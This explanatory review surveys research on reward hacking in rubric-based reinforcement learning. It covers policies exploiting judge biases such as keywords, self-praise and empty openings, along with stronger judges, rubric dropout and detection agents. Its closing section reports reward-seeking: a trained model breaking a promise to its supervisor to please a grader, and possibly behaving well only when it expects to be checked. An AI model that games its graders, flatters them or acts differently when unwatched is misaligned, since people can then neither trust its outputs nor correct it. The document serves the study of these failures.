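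The likely reason is that it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria for correctness or omission that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became much longer and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics to test the explanation. But the incentive is clear, since each additional claim is another chance to meet a criterion and seldom lowers the score.

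Rubrics also allow a kind of gaming that a single overall score doesn't, in which an answer earns credit by nearly meeting a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion and all three frontier models rejected it. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts, for example by giving a drug's dose but not its maximum duration. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or didn't support as required. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

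### CHERRL: giving a judge a known bias

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases and nobody knows the true quality of the answers, so it is hard to say when gaming began or what caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this with CHERRL, a training environment in which the researchers choose the bias. One judge scores each answer against the rubric. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature and adds a bonus if it finds it:

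training reward = clean score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on the sum, while the researchers track the clean score separately.

The experiments tested four biases. The keyword bias rewarded particular words or phrases, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free". The format bias rewarded a rigid three-part structure, and the tone bias rewarded blessings and reassuring closings. The self-praise bias rewarded statements that the answer was good or met the user's needs. Self-praise is a natural weakness to test because an AI judge reads an answer's claims about its own quality along with the rest of the answer. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which contains medical conversations.

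The researchers tracked the gap between the training reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers with the rewarded feature. They dated the start of hacking to the step when both had passed their thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Bias | Start of hacking, VerInstruct | Start of hacking, HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
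| Keywords | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Format | Step 301 | None |
| Tone | None | Step 68 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

Six of the eight settings produced hacking, with the training reward climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the other two, the rewarded behaviour was too rare for the policy to find in the time available. That fits the earlier arithmetic, in which training amplifies a behaviour slowly if the base policy seldom shows it, but they didn't train for longer to check.

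How soon the policy exploits a behaviour seems to depend on whether that behaviour goes along with good answers early in training. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. Learning the task therefore discouraged self-praise at first, and the bonus took a long time to overcome this. Keywords and reassuring closings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and the policy exploited them much sooner. Within each dataset, the order in which the policy began exploiting the three behaviours fits this explanation. Six runs is a small sample, but the order also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

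Once hacking began, the behaviour usually spread quickly. The exception was the three-part format, which was hard for the small policy to produce. When asked for it directly, the policy succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 95–100% for the other behaviours.

The trained models also did worse on separate tests of the skill they had trained on:

| Training | Instruction following (IFBench) | Medical answers (HealthBench) |
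| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No added bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Keyword bias | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Format bias | 27.3 | – |
| Tone bias | – | 43.2 |
| Self-praise bias | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise appeared last and did the most damage. The keyword and tone policies still beat the untrained model on HealthBench, so a developer who compared only those scores would have seen a small gain and missed most of the lost improvement. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also uses an AI judge, was even less informative. The self-praise policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on it, up from 10.3 before training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may reward some of the same habits.

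The clean score excludes only the added bonus. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, so any bias that model already had still counted as quality. A natural bias is unlikely to be as consistent as a fixed bonus of 0.5 points, so the onsets are a poor guide to how soon hacking would begin in ordinary training.

### Detecting the start from training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. It is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus or the clean score. The agent compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and then narrows down when the change began. In four of the six hacked runs, the better version of the agent placed the start within the range of steps given by the 12 threshold combinations. In the other two, it fell outside the range by five and six steps. Claude Code, a general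 coding agent, found hacking in all six runs but dated its start less accurately than Wang's agent with every model tested. Simpler monitors that judged sampled steps one at a time missed the hacking in three runs.

The agent was better at finding when hacking began than at identifying the type of hacking. For example, it described the reassuring closings as padding with commentary. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a run without it.

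### Answer order, self-preference and empty answers

Some judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Fein and colleagues tested this in reward models by moving the correct option of multiple-choice questions between positions A and D. All five models showed a position bias, with deviations of 2–28% across positions. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, and the newer models each favoured at least one position. A policy trained on such questions could gain reward by guessing the favoured letter when it is unsure.

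Position bias is less of a problem when an AI judge compares two whole answers. The policy can't choose which answer comes first, so it can't exploit the bias, and the developer can run the comparison in both orders. The bias still adds noise to the reward if the developer uses only one order.

AI judges can also favour their own answers. Quan and colleagues list this self-preference as a known bias, along with position and length. Reward models similarly rank answers from models that share their base slightly higher on average, according to Malik and colleagues, cited by Fein and colleagues. Malik and colleagues also found that RLHF performs better when the policy and reward model share a base, which could be a real advantage or partly the result of a shared style.

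Self-preference probably distorts comparisons between models more than it distorts training, because GRPO cancels out any bonus that every answer in a group receives. It would still affect the policy when some answers in a group match the judge's style more closely than others.

In the most extreme cases, an AI judge gives a high score to an answer with no content, such as an opening that promises to reason step by step and then stops. The judge may have learned that such openings usually come before good solutions, and score the opening as if the solution were there. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of predicting which of a judge's flaws training will exploit, cites earlier work on this problem, *One token to fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Even a rare error of this kind can matter in GRPO. If one empty answer in a group of eight scores 1 and the rest score 0, the update strongly reinforces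 the empty one. This is one of the easiest kinds of gaming to notice because the answers become absurdly short.

### Stronger judges, more judges and changing rubrics

A stronger judge greatly reduces reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same policy with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and relatively weak judge, and with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share, by weight, that all three frontier models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions. Overall quality, rated without a rubric, fell less than half as much with the strong judge. It still fell, because even a perfect judge can't penalise errors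 that the rubric doesn't mention.

As with human raters, averaging the scores of several judges reduces only the errors they don't share. If one of four judges gives a phrase an undeserved 0.5 points, averaging cuts the bonus to 0.125. If all four make the same mistake, the bonus stays at 0.5, so training shifts towards exploiting the weaknesses the judges share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment on school mathematics problems with four small models from different families as judges. The average reward was smoother than with one judge, and accuracy rose at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as had happened with a single judge.

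Different judges can also reject the same correct answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that when a judge rejects correct answers in a consistent pattern, the policy generalises from those errors. If several judges share this pattern, the policy learns to refuse even when they score answers as a jury. Random mistakes are less harmful because they give the policy no pattern to learn.

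Finer rubrics should help when an answer meets only part of a criterion. A criterion that requires a dose and a maximum duration could become two, so that an answer giving only the dose earns half the points. More specific criteria would also make generic tricks less useful. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, note that rubrics often repeat criteria such as "well-organized" across prompts. A policy can then earn those points on every such prompt by opening with a tidy list, whatever the content. Writing specific criteria for thousands of prompts is hard, so they tried changing which criteria count.

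Rubric dropout removes a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. Every answer in a GRPO group is scored on the same shortened rubric, so the scores remain comparable. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently scored answers on separate benchmarks. The table shows Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Training | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
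| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, ten points higher than the late average with half the criteria dropped. But it is hard to know when to stop, because GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising after Claude's had begun to fall, and Claude cost 20 times as much to use.

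Several criteria may also cover nearly the same requirement. If three do and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved Claude's scores at the same dropout rate.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal for when to stop training that doesn't need a second judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it is to write the same answers without the rubric. As the policy learns what the rubrics require, the difference between the two likelihoods shrinks. In all four main runs, this measure closely tracked the frontier models' scores (correlations of 0.91–0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. It can't detect flaws in the rubric, because its standard is the answers written with that rubric.

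### Reward-seeking

A policy can learn every habit described so far without any internal representation of a judge. In CHERRL, answers that ended with "feel free" scored higher, so training made that ending more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) instead studies reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, an evaluation or a monitor that watches the model in use.

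*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a blog post by the same team, gives an example. A user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader, ignores the user's request and answers 4.

Examples like this are unreliable as a measurement, because a model may not believe what it reads in a prompt, or may recognise the situation as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. They make two copies of the same model:

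- The first copy learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops.
- The second copy learns the reverse.

Both copies then do the same coding tasks. The grader gap is the rate of list comprehensions in the first copy's code minus the rate in the second's. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points toward the grader's preference. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap near zero, and one that followed users would have a negative gap.

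The design depends on the parties having opposite preferences. In early experiments that taught only one party's preference, models often inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing, so a change in coding style didn't show whom the model was trying to please. The documents also never show a model acting on the preferences, so the model being trained has no example to imitate.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, in a capabilities-focused run with no safety training. They tested three choices of coding style on 14 evaluations and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three grew during training. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever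 the documents described. The gap grew clearly on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but results were mixed on two other evaluations.

The effect extended to honesty. In the promise task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the job only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

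Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests provide a check on the method. The grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, where the training to cheat had a weaker effect, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

The trend comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, so it is still unknown whether training a chatbot on a learned preference reward or a rubric has the same effect.

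A reward-seeking model and a model acting out of habit should respond differently when they learn that the grader's preferences have changed. If a model ends its answers with "feel free" out of habit, teaching it that the grader now dislikes the phrase should change little until further training makes the phrase less common, whereas a reward-seeker should drop the phrase as soon as its belief changes. The line between the two isn't sharp, since models can represent their graders in varying degrees, and a model with a narrow habit of cheating may cheat without considering the grader at all.

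Correcting the reward may work less well on a reward-seeker than on a model that has only learned a habit. Penalising a habit makes it less common, often even on prompts outside the training set. Højmark and colleagues worry that penalising a reward-seeker may only teach it what this grader rewards. It could then behave well whenever it predicts that this grader will score it, and return to the old behaviour when it predicts that nobody will check.
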